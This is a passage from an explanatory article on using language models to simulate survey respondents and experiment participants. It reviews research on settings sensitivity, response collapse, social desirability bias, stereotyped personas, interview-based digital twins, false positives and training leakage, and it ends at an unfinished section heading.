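Market researchers have a further problem, because survey answers may be a poor guide to what people buy. Colgate and PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy, compared simulated consumers with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys of purchase intent, which is how likely people say they are to buy a product. Even a perfect match would show only that a model can predict survey answers.

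Suppose 60% of people in a survey say they would buy toothpaste A and 50% say they would buy toothpaste B. In the shops, 6% buy A and 9% buy B, because B is cheaper and has a better place on the shelf. A simulation that returns exactly 60% and 50% could be a good replacement for the survey, but it would have the same fault of wrongly suggesting that A will sell better. A company has to compare the simulated answers with sales to find out whether they predict sales.

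Simulated respondents can also miss minority tastes. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Verasight asked people and a model questions that allowed several answers, and the model systematically left out some options that people chose. A company using simulated respondents to look for a small group of customers with an unusual preference could wrongly conclude that the group doesn't exist.

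### How far the researcher's settings move the result

Anyone who creates a silicon sample has to choose a model, a prompt format, how much to include in each profile, and a temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Cummins tested how much these choices matter by varying them while keeping the human data fixed.

The first of Cummins's two studies used 85 people who had completed two psychological questionnaires. One measured the belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. The two scores had a correlation of 0.26 among the real participants. Cummins then simulated the same 85 people with 252 combinations of settings, which produced correlations from −0.40 to 0.78. A researcher could therefore have chosen defensible settings and reported that people who believe in a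 just world strongly prefer one group, strongly prefer the other, or have no preference.

Small changes in settings could change the results substantially. The most accurate combination of settings, which used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave a correlation of 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the correlation to −0.18, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced it to 0.00. Settings that did well on one measure, such as ranking the participants correctly, often did badly on another.

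With so few people, though, the real data are also unstable. When Cummins repeatedly split the participants into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, only slightly less than the simulations' typical error of 0.26. But the seven combinations that did best on this comparison used little or no demographic information, so the personas contributed almost nothing to their success.

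The second study's results are harder to attribute to a small sample. Cummins reran the third experiment of Argyle and colleagues with 500 of the original ANES participants and 66 combinations of settings, 53 of which produced enough usable answers to analyse. The correlation between simulated and human associations was 0.72 in the original GPT-3 data. In the rerun, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The highest correlation came from GPT-3.5 at a high temperature, with profiles written as a narrative. The lowest came from Llama 3.3, a newer model, at a temperature of zero, with shorter profiles in the original interview format. Argyle and colleagues could have reached a considerably more or less optimistic conclusion had they made other reasonable choices.

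Even the order of the facts in a profile can change the results. Kennedy and colleagues gave a model the same information about respondents in the same words, changing only the order, and some estimates of public opinion moved by ten points or more. A conventional margin of error doesn't cover this uncertainty, since it describes only how much an estimate would vary between samples drawn with the same settings.

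Settings that work well for one task may work badly for another. GPT-3.5 with full profiles and a temperature of 1.5 performed best in the second study but worse than about three quarters of the alternatives in the first. Cummins recommends fixing the purpose and the measure of success in advance, reporting the results for all plausible settings, and choosing between settings on one part of the human data before testing the best one on the rest.

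Cummins tried this last procedure himself. It worked fairly well on the election data, where the winning settings scored 0.88 on the first half of the participants and 0.80 on the second. In the smaller study, the winning settings gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, where the human figure was 0.165, but −0.02 in the second, where the human figure was 0.357. Choosing settings reliably therefore takes a fairly large sample of human answers to the questions being studied, and Cummins asks why a researcher who must collect that sample anyway would not put the effort into human data instead.

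## Why are simulated people distorted, and does richer information help?

Better settings can't fix every error, because some appear with almost every model and prompt. Simulated people agree with one another too much, and they often resemble a stereotype of their group more than its actual members. These errors come partly from how developers train chatbots and partly from how little information a short profile contains. Researchers who use a finished model can't do much about its training, but they can collect more information about the people they want to simulate.

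### One persona, one answer

Suppose 60 of 100 real women who fit the bus driver's profile would say they trust the federal government some of the time, and 40 would say never. If a researcher runs the persona prompt 100 times, the answers should also split about 60 to 40, provided the model gives the two answers those probabilities.

In practice, repeated calls to a model often fail to reproduce a split in answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they reversed the percentages, it answered B every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. That was easy because the prompt had already stated the percentages, but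 it makes the sampling failure more informative, since the model returned only the likelier answer despite having been given the right numbers.

The model's internal scores show how lopsided its choice was. A language model gives each possible token a score, and the sampling software turns the difference between two scores into odds:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{(z_A - z_B)/T}$$

Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the scores and $T$ is the temperature. In this test $z_A - z_B$ was 14.75, so at a temperature of 1 the model was about 2.5 million times as likely to answer A as B. Odds of 7 to 3 would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

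Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to post-training. They tested OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, on five splits of this kind. Its average error, measured as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, was 0.24 after pre-training and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three stages of post-training. Another model got no worse when its developers continued its pre-training on ordinary text and code, but its error rose from 0.20 to 0.54 when they trained it to follow instructions. A likely reason is that post-training usually rewards each reply separately, so a model does best by always giving the reply that earns the highest reward. These comparisons used small models, and newer commercial models differ considerably from one another. On the 70/30 task, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer 77% of the time, close to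 the 70% target, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in every call.

The collapse also affects real opinion questions. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each of 20 Pew survey questions 50 times as each of five personas. In 57 of the 100 combinations of persona and question, all 50 answers were identical.

To see what this does to a silicon sample, split the variation in people's answers $Y$ into two parts, where $X$ is the profile:

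$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])$$

Opinions vary among people who share a profile, and average answers also differ between profiles. A model that gives one fixed answer per profile removes the first kind of variation, so simulated opinions vary too little overall. It also makes the profile appear to explain far too much. If narrow majorities of Democrats and Republicans take opposite sides on a tax, a model that always returns the most common answer for each party makes both parties unanimous, and party then predicts every simulated person's view perfectly. The simulated sample therefore looks much more divided by party than the real country.

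The simplest fix is to ask the model for the distribution of answers instead of sampling answers one at a time. On 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues compared the usual method, one answer from each of 100 personas, with a single request for the percentage of people who would choose each option. The single request cut the error from 0.46 to 0.22. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question didn't help, so the error didn't come from a poor choice of personas. But an error of 0.22 still means that 22 of every 100 answers are assigned to the wrong option. Pew had also published these surveys, so the model may have partly recalled the results, and its accuracy on a new question could be lower.

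A single description of the population also contains no individuals, so it can't show whether the people who distrust the government are the ones who dislike the tax. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model how likely each persona is to give each answer, then using ordinary software to draw an answer at random from those probabilities. Verasight's Senate forecasts used nearly this method.

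Another proposal is to ask the model for many respondents' answers at once. When Jang and colleagues requested lists of 20 answers, the lists matched the splits stated in the prompt almost exactly, with an average error of 0.03, whereas lists of one answer failed as before. However, the 20 answers are not independent. When asked for coin flips, the model mostly alternated heads and tails, and ten separate lists had their entries in nearly the same order. Each list in effect restates the model's description of the split, so a second list adds almost no information. Because the prompt stated the splits, this test is also weak evidence about how well the method works for opinions that the model has to estimate.

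Asking one persona many questions at once is another shortcut that doesn't fix the problem. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey, asking either a few questions at a time or the whole questionnaire in one call. The single call halved the cost and was slightly more accurate on average. But with both methods, practically every simulated Singaporean agreed that immigration fills important job vacancies. The real participants averaged 1.24 on a scale from 0 ("disagree") to 2 ("agree").

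When a study needs a separate answer from each persona, for example because agents will later act on their opinions, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the question's wording, the order of the options and the position of the profile between calls. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost, while changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. It also brought the differences between Democratic and Republican personas closer to the real ones, so the added variation was more than noise. Still, a persona that changes its answer because the options were reordered doesn't disagree with the others for any reason a real person would have, so the method is better for recovering how widely opinion varies than for finding out who holds which opinion.

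### Answers that sound good

People tend to give survey answers that others would approve of, a tendency called social desirability bias. Language models do it too, and in a simulation their bias adds to whatever bias the real respondents had. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) gave three models 5,441 profiles each and asked ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. For nine of the questions, the researchers judged one answer to be the socially approved one, such as more government help with health insurance.

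For most of these questions, the gap is the share of simulated respondents who gave the approved answer minus the share of real respondents who did. For rating scales, it is the difference in average position as a fraction of the scale. The average gap was 0.22 for a small Llama model, 0.12 for a larger one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini, so all three leaned towards the approved answers on average. The larger Llama model had the smallest average gap partly because its errors cancelled out. It gave the approved answer too often on racial diversity and not often enough on gay marriage.

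This doesn't establish that the models were avoiding disapproval. On all nine questions the approved answer was also the more left-wing one, so a model that overestimated how left-wing the public is would produce much the same gap. The two questions that barely divided left and right are a better test, but their results were mixed. The larger Llama model was strongly biased towards the approved answer on the drug addiction question, while GPT-4.1-mini erred in the opposite direction on the gender roles question.

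The Singapore simulations show a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), real participants rated benefit fraud 2.5 on average, while their simulated counterparts rated it 1.0. If "never" was the most common human answer, the sampling failure could also explain this gap, so the two causes are hard to separate once the simulations have been run.

Chapala and colleagues tried several remedies that survey researchers use with people. Rewriting the questions in more neutral language and in the third person ("How would this respondent assess...") narrowed the gap for the small Llama model and GPT-4.1-mini but widened it for the larger Llama model. Asking the model to answer honestly and promising not to judge it did not consistently help, and made GPT-4.1-mini worse, possibly because such a promise reassures a nervous person but gives a model no information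 about what the respondent thinks. The third-person question at least makes it clear that the researcher wants a prediction about somebody else. Most of the improvements varied so much from question to question that they may not carry over to new ones.

### Groups seen from the outside

People rarely begin a forum post by stating their race, age and disabilities. Text that mentions a demographic label is often about the group, and outsiders may well have written it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argued in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that a model prompted with such a label will therefore tend to produce what outsiders think of the group.

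To test this, researchers collected free-text answers from 3,200 people covering 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others, the outsiders, answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then compared four models' answers with both sets, using six measures of similarity. On the question of what it is like to have a given identity in America, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. One model's answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, began with regret at being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", which a blind person would be unlikely to mention first when giving their views on immigration.

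The result was even stronger for white people, at 23 of 24. Wang and colleagues suggest that white Americans rarely mention their own race, so other people write most of the text that mentions it. They found no such effect on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature turned the answers into gibberish before they became as varied as people's. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of actual members, presumably because names are attached to what people write themselves. All four models date from 2023, so the exact counts are weak evidence about current ones, but newer models still learn from text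 that seldom identifies its authors.

Flattening matters most for people with unusual combinations of traits. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) used survey data to identify such personas, such as a liberal who wants more military spending. Models were 9.7% less likely to follow these personas than typical ones, and sometimes argued for the stereotypical position even when the prompt stated the opposite. Models trained on human feedback followed personas better but expressed a narrower range of views.

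Caricature also occurs outside politics. In *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models simulated 9,249 participants' answers to a 2012 American survey about which of 17 kinds of music they liked. The simulated people liked more kinds of music than the real participants did, and the models exaggerated the real differences in taste between men and women and between racial groups.

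### Two hours of interview instead of a profile

A model given only five or ten facts about a person has little choice but to rely on what is typical. The fullest test of whether more information helps is a study by Park and colleagues (latest version November 2026), in which 1,052 American adults each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer asked questions from the American Voices Project, an existing study of American lives, on topics ranging from childhood to experiences of arrest. It also made up about 80 follow-up questions per person. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality test, five economic games for real money and five experiments, and repeated them all two weeks later.

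The researchers built five simulations of each person with Claude Opus 5.5. One received only demographic facts, one a short self-description, one the person's survey answers, one the interview transcript, and one both the answers and the transcript. To stop the model from looking up the answers, they removed each target question from the survey data. They also compared every survey question with every interview question (54,694 pairs) and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions.

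The table gives the results for the remaining 150 questions. Its last column rescales each result so that 0% is the score from always guessing the most common answer and 100% is how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later.

| Method | Correct answers | Position between the two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
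| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% | 66% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Simulations based on demographics, the kind behind most silicon samples, were barely more accurate than ignoring individual differences. The interview got the model halfway to matching how consistently people repeat their own answers, and adding survey answers got it two thirds of the way. An interview much shorter than two hours might be enough, since accuracy was still 67.1% with a random fifth of each transcript. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews did nearly as well as the full text (68.7%), so the benefit came mostly from what people said rather than how they said it.

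The interview transcripts contained direct answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Such inference is a sensible way to predict answers, but it works only if the interview covered something relevant.

The decision trees, a conventional statistical method, are an important comparison because they involve no language model. They predict a person's answer from their demographics and other survey answers, after training on how other participants answered the same question. They did about as well as Claude did with its full set of information. But they need hundreds of real answers to the target question, whereas Claude could attempt a question that nobody had yet answered.

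Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on other participants' answers to the target questions. It reached 75.2%, the best result of all, when given interviews and surveys, but only 62.2% when given demographics alone. Training on hundreds of people's answers did not make up for knowing little about the person being simulated.

Three of the study's researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data. The researchers registered their main comparisons in advance, but not the fine-tuned models, the measures of distortion or the simulations that used survey answers. Those results are therefore more exploratory than the headline accuracy of the simulations based on interviews.

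### Eight distortions

A simulation can predict many individual answers and still misrepresent the population. Park and colleagues therefore collected eight distortions from earlier research and measured each of them in the demographic simulations and in those built from interviews and surveys. The share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{D_{\text{demographic}} - D_{\text{rich}}}{D_{\text{demographic}} - D_{\text{human}}}$$

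where each $D$ is the value of the measure for one set of answers. A result of 100% would mean that the richer simulations matched people exactly.

| Distortion | Measure | Demographic | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Distance from the real average, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Compressed variance | Spread of answers relative to the real spread | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
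| Distorted distributions | Average number of answer options by which responses would have to move to match | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-correlated items | Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Collapse onto one dimension | Share of all variation that a single underlying scale explains | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
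| Inflated experimental effects | Simulated effect divided by the real one | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality | Lean towards the choice that earns the most money | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median is 53.5%. Several rows of the table show too little spread and attitudes that follow ideology too closely, as one would expect from a model that gives a single answer per profile. Richer information may reduce these errors without fixing the sampling failure. If two women with the same demographic profile give different interviews, the model now has two profiles instead of one, so it can reproduce some of the disagreement it used to erase.

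Richer information closed half of the gap between simulated and real people, but the remaining distortion was large. Attitudes in the richer simulations correlated with ideology at 0.38, compared with 0.26 among people, and the five experiments' effects were typically still almost five times too large. The fine-tuned model closed a median of 69.3% of the gap, but only 28% when given demographics alone.

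Richer information also narrowed some of the gaps in accuracy between groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2. Those groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they answered when asked again. The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

The simulations clearly failed on the economic games, such as the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the demographic simulations missed people's actual choices by 0.27 on average, and the simulations given the most information missed by 0.29. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and people who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The fine-tuned model had a somewhat smaller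 error of 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer and made them too generous rather than too calculating.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves and what they value, which may not determine how they act when money is at stake. Someone who sincerely describes herself as generous may still keep most of the money when asked to share it. This evidence gives researchers reason to use interview-based simulations to study survey attitudes, but not decisions with money at stake.

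### What "85% accurate" meant

The 2024 version of the study became known for reporting that simulations built from interviews were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey. That figure is the simulations' raw accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. If people give the same answers 79.5% of the time when asked again, as in the latest version, 85% corresponds to about 68% of answers correct.

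The 85% score is misleading if readers take zero as the starting point. Always guessing the most common answer already scores 75% on this scale, so 85% is only about two fifths of the way from that baseline to people's own consistency.

Toubia and colleagues built digital twins from each participant's answers to over 500 questions in their dataset, Twin-2K-500. The twins scored 72%, or 88% after normalisation, but Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that nobody had compared them with simulations based on demographics alone. Toubia also worked on this follow-up, which invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

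Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Full twins, which had more than 500 answers per person, averaged 0.748, almost no better than the 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts. A model given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and even random answers scored 0.629.

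The extra answers did help distinguish one person from another. The correlation between twins and people on a given outcome rose from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197 with the full data. Correlation can rise without the answers becoming more accurate, as an example from Peng and colleagues shows. Two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins give 3 for both, and full twins give 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off either way, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. A correlation of 0.2 is still weak. The twins' averages weren't very accurate either. The researchers estimate that the error was about what one would get by asking ten people.

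Rich information helped a lot in Park and colleagues' study but little in the mega-study, probably because the first study's information was closer to what the researchers wanted to predict. They used life stories and survey answers to predict other survey answers on politics, religion and family. The mega-study used personality tests and economic preferences to predict reactions to unfamiliar material, which is closer to what most users of digital twins want to do. The failure on economic games also fits this explanation. The model could be part of the reason too, since Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 in the mega-study, but this is less convincing because later models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

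The two studies also differ on whether a twin is closer to its person or to the underlying model. In the mega-study, full twins were closer to a simulation given no personal information than to the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the same for demographic simulations, which matched the generic answer 75% of the time and the real person's answer 61% of the time. Simulations that used interviews and surveys matched the generic answer less often (64%) than the real person's (73%). Researchers can make this comparison for any set of twins if they have some of the real people's answers. If the twins are closer to the generic simulation, their answers mostly reflect the model's defaults.

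Rich twins cost $60 per participant for the interview and the first round of surveys, so they make sense mainly when a researcher will reuse them for many questions close to the original material. Familiar test questions can make them look more widely useful than they are. In the mega-study, twins strongly reproduced a classic demonstration of the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, but showed no such effect in a newly designed version, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic one.

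## Can simulations predict the results of experiments on people?

A simulation that misstates public opinion may still correctly predict the effect of a new message. For one common kind of experiment, language models predict such effects about as well as groups of human forecasters do. They are much worse at determining whether an effect exists.

### Seventy survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, such as two arguments for the same policy, and then ask everyone the same questions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 of these experiments, all with nationally representative American samples and plans registered in advance. GPT-4 simulated how representative samples of Americans would answer in each condition, and the differences between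 conditions gave the simulated treatment effects. These had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

The final version of the study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. That is about 1,700 participants per experiment, so most of the human results should be fairly precise. This matters because even a perfect forecast would correlate imperfectly with noisy measurements. The simulated effects were systematically too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, a Queensland University of Technology researcher who wrote a commentary on the study. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

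The *Nature* study also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions within one large experiment. The predictions correlated less strongly with these 606 effects, though about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Ranking twenty messages with the same aim is probably harder than telling an experiment with large effects from one with small effects, and a correlation across 70 different experiments depends on both. The megastudy results are therefore more relevant to a charity choosing between letters than the 0.85 correlation across the 70 experiments.

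GPT-4 generally did well across demographic groups, but Bickley notes that it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Pew's digital twins made especially large errors about Republicans' opinions, though the two studies used different models and questions.

A model may not need to play individual people to predict an experiment's results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had GPT-4 forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. A single experiment can't show that GPT-4 is better than the experts, but it suggests that much of the accuracy comes from general knowledge of how such experiments turn out, which a model can use with or without personas.

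### Significant effects that people did not show

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 156 published experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects. They also gave statistically significant results, meaning differences so large that chance alone would rarely produce them, in 68% to 83% of the cases where the original study had found no significant result.

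To work out what a significant simulated result is worth, both rates have to come from the same model. In the first version of the study, which covered 154 experiments, GPT-4 reproduced 317 of 417 significant main effects, or 76.0%, and gave significant results for 71.6% of the null ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{significant in simulation} \mid \text{effect in people})}{P(\text{significant in simulation} \mid \text{no effect in people})} = \frac{0.760}{0.716} \approx 1.06$$

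If a researcher simulated tests of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 were true, the simulation would return significant effects for 76 of the true ones and 644 of the false ones. About 10.5% of those 720 hypotheses would be true, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. The most favourable pair of rates in the later version, 81% for true hypotheses and 68% for false ones, would raise the figure to only about 12%.

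This calculation is somewhat too harsh. A reproduced effect counted only if it went in the right direction, but a false positive seems to have counted in either direction. If false positives were equally likely to go either way, only half would support the researcher's hypothesis. The ratio would then be about 2.1, and a significant effect in the predicted direction would raise a prior probability of 10% to 19%. But the share is probably more than half, because a model that infers an experiment's purpose will tend to err in the expected direction.

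The published results used to judge simulations are also sometimes wrong. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports on repeats of experiments that had originally found an effect. Replication rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success, with a median of 49.3%. Some null results must be wrong too, because small studies miss real effects. Suppose that half of the significant findings in the Cui study reflect real effects, and that a fifth of the null findings missed one. GPT-4's two rates would then imply that it reports an effect in 83% of cases where one exists and 69% of cases where none does, a ratio of about 1.2. Errors in the literature therefore understate the model's ability to tell real effects from absent ones, but under these assumptions that ability is still small.

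It is better to test simulations against findings that somebody has retested. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used 14 such studies, of which nine had replicated and five had not. That is the right design, but with only five failed replications, each additional false positive raises the estimated false positive rate by 20 percentage points. Park and colleagues avoided relying on earlier findings in their five experiments by comparing the simulated effects with those they measured in their own participants.

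Simulations produce so many false positives partly because significance depends on how much answers vary as well as on how far apart the averages are. If nearly everyone in each simulated group gives the same answer, even a tiny difference between the groups will be statistically significant. The variation missing from the simulated answers is mostly real disagreement between people, so the extra certainty is misleading. Cui and colleagues offer a more favorable explanation, suggesting that the simulated data may simply be less noisy than human answers.

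### How both results can be true

The high correlation in the 70 experiments is compatible with the false positives in the 156, because correlation measures whether larger simulated effects go with larger real ones. Doubling every simulated effect would not change the correlation.

Suppose a charity has simulated and then actually sent many letters. The real effects on donations averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The simulated effects also averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the correlation between the two was 0.85. The best straight-line prediction for a new letter is

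$$\hat\tau_{\text{real}} = r\,\frac{s_{\text{real}}}{s_{\text{sim}}}\,\tau_{\text{sim}} = 0.85 \times \frac{4}{8} \times \tau_{\text{sim}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a treatment effect, $s$ is a standard deviation and $r$ is the correlation. The typical error of this prediction is $4\sqrt{1-0.85^2}$, or about 2.1 points.

If the simulation gives an effect of 12 points, the charity should expect about 5, give or take 2, so the letter very probably works. If it gives an effect of 2 points, the charity should expect 0.9, also give or take 2, and can't be confident that the letter works. With 100,000 simulated donors, those 2 points would be highly statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for the randomness of the simulated donors. The charity needs to know how much the results of earlier simulations differed from reality.

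If simulated effects correlate well with real ones, a charity with fifty letters can use simulations to decide which to try on real donors first. Once it has picked five, it still has to measure their effects on people.

Researchers also can't always count on a correlation of 0.85. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation in the Cui study at roughly 0.5. The original experiments may account for some of this difference, since published effects are often noisy and exaggerated. In the replication project, the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The Cui simulations produced effects two to three times as large as the published ones. If the published effects were inflated, the simulations overstated the true effects by even more.

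Simulations reproduce interactions less reliably than main effects. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when a photograph increases donations among older people but not younger ones. The models in the Cui study reproduced 46% to 63% of interactions. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which covered published research on media, simulations reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 27% of interactions. Interactions are also less likely to replicate in people, so some of the failures may be due to errors in the original findings. Still, a simulation is less likely to predict correctly which customers will respond to an advert than whether the advert works on average.

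Simulations also reproduced fewer findings on socially sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics. Post-training is a plausible cause. If people rate a job application lower when the applicant's name suggests a minority background, a model trained to treat applicants equally may show no difference. A researcher could then conclude that the discrimination has disappeared.

### When the price changes, so does everything unstated

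Some errors come from how researchers build a simulated experiment, and a better model would not necessarily remove them. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) argues that changing one detail in a prompt also changes what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how price affects sales of orange juice. One group of personas reads that a bottle costs $2, the other that it costs $6, and each persona decides whether to buy. In a real shop, the experimenter would change the label and leave the rest alone. In the simulation, a $6 bottle suggests a better brand, a more expensive shop or a year in which all juice costs more. If $u$ stands for these unstated circumstances, the simulated demand at price $p$ is

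$$P(\text{buy} \mid p) = \sum_u P(u \mid p)\,P(\text{buy} \mid p, u)$$

A fair test of the price $p$ needs the other circumstances $u$ to have the same distribution at both prices, so $P(u \mid p)$ must equal $P(u)$. In the simulation, that distribution changes with the price. Suppose 60% of shoppers buy the juice at $2, and 10% buy it at $6 if rival brands still cost $2. If the model assumes that rival brands have also gone up to $6, it may predict that 50% will buy the juice. The price rise then appears to reduce the share of shoppers who buy it by 10 percentage points, when the true reduction is 50.

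Assigning the prompts at random doesn't remove this confounding. Randomisation ensures that the two groups of personas are alike, but the price itself changes the circumstances after the assignment. The experiment still correctly measures the prompt's effect on the model, so the confounding is a problem only when the model is used as a stand-in for people.

Stating the circumstances, such as the shop, the brand and the rivals' prices, is an imperfect remedy because the list has no natural end and mentioning a detail makes it prominent. For example, it puts rival brands' prices in front of a shopper who would never have looked at them. Gui and Toubia instead propose telling the model about the experimental design, including that the researcher is varying only the price. In their tests, this brought the simulated results closer to those of a real pricing experiment.

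However, the simulated participants are then no longer blind to the experiment. Researchers usually hide the design from real participants because people who know what a study is testing may change their behaviour. A model given the design may likewise return the result the design suggests. Its prediction is then closer to an expert forecast than to a simulated choice, which is acceptable if the researcher only wants to know how sales will change.

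Confounding is probably less of a problem in survey experiments, because real participants also fill in what the text leaves out. If both people and the model take a $6 price as a sign of quality, that inference is part of the effect the researcher wants to predict. This may be one reason the predictions in the Hewitt study were so accurate. Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, with real shops and rival prices that a prompt can only partly describe. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports an accuracy of 78% for these. If most published field experiments found that the treatment worked, however, always predicting success would also score well, so the significance of that figure depends on the mix of outcomes.

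### Results the model may have read

A model may also predict an experiment correctly because its training data included the study's materials or results. This is called training leakage, and it makes a simulation's record look better than its performance will be on experiments that nobody has run. The digital twins that showed the classic default effect but not a new version of it are a likely example.

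The cleanest way to test whether a model is recalling published results is to compare dates. A model can't have read results that became public after its training cutoff, the date when developers stopped collecting its training text. Hewitt and colleagues separately analyzed unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The correlation for these studies was 0.90, slightly higher than for the whole archive, which is strong evidence that memory of specific results doesn't explain the model's success. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for studies not published or publicly posted by the cutoff.

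GPT-4's age is an advantage for this test. A model from late 2026 could have been trained on almost all of the 70 experiments and the *Nature* paper about them, so it could produce a higher correlation without being better at predicting new results. To test newer models, researchers need to use unpublished experiments or record predictions before collecting the human data, as Verasight did for the Senate races.

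Researchers can also ask a model to identify an experiment, as Barrie and Törnberg did with the naming game. A correct answer shows that leakage is possible, but not that it affected the simulation. Failure to identify the study is weaker evidence against leakage, because a model may have learned the result without being able to name its source. A third option is to test the same idea in a new scenario with different materials. If the effect disappears in the simulation but not in people, the model probably depended on the familiar version.

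None of these tests rules out a more general kind of leakage. Published papers mostly report hypotheses that worked, so a model can learn that an experiment's apparent hypothesis is usually right. That would make its predictions more accurate for published successes, but it would also lead the model to predict effects where there are none, much as the simulations in the Cui study did. Testing on studies published after the training cutoff can't reveal this bias unless enough of them found null results.

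Hullman and colleagues describe how researchers commonly check a model against some human results, then apply it to related questions without collecting more human data. The new questions may differ only slightly from the tested ones, such as in the number of rounds in a game, or they may differ greatly. One paper they discuss presents a model that can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". Leakage makes even small changes risky, because the scenario with human data is often well known, while the scenario of interest is new. Methods for combining simulated and human data also rely on a formal assumption of no leakage.

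### Classic experiments and a money game

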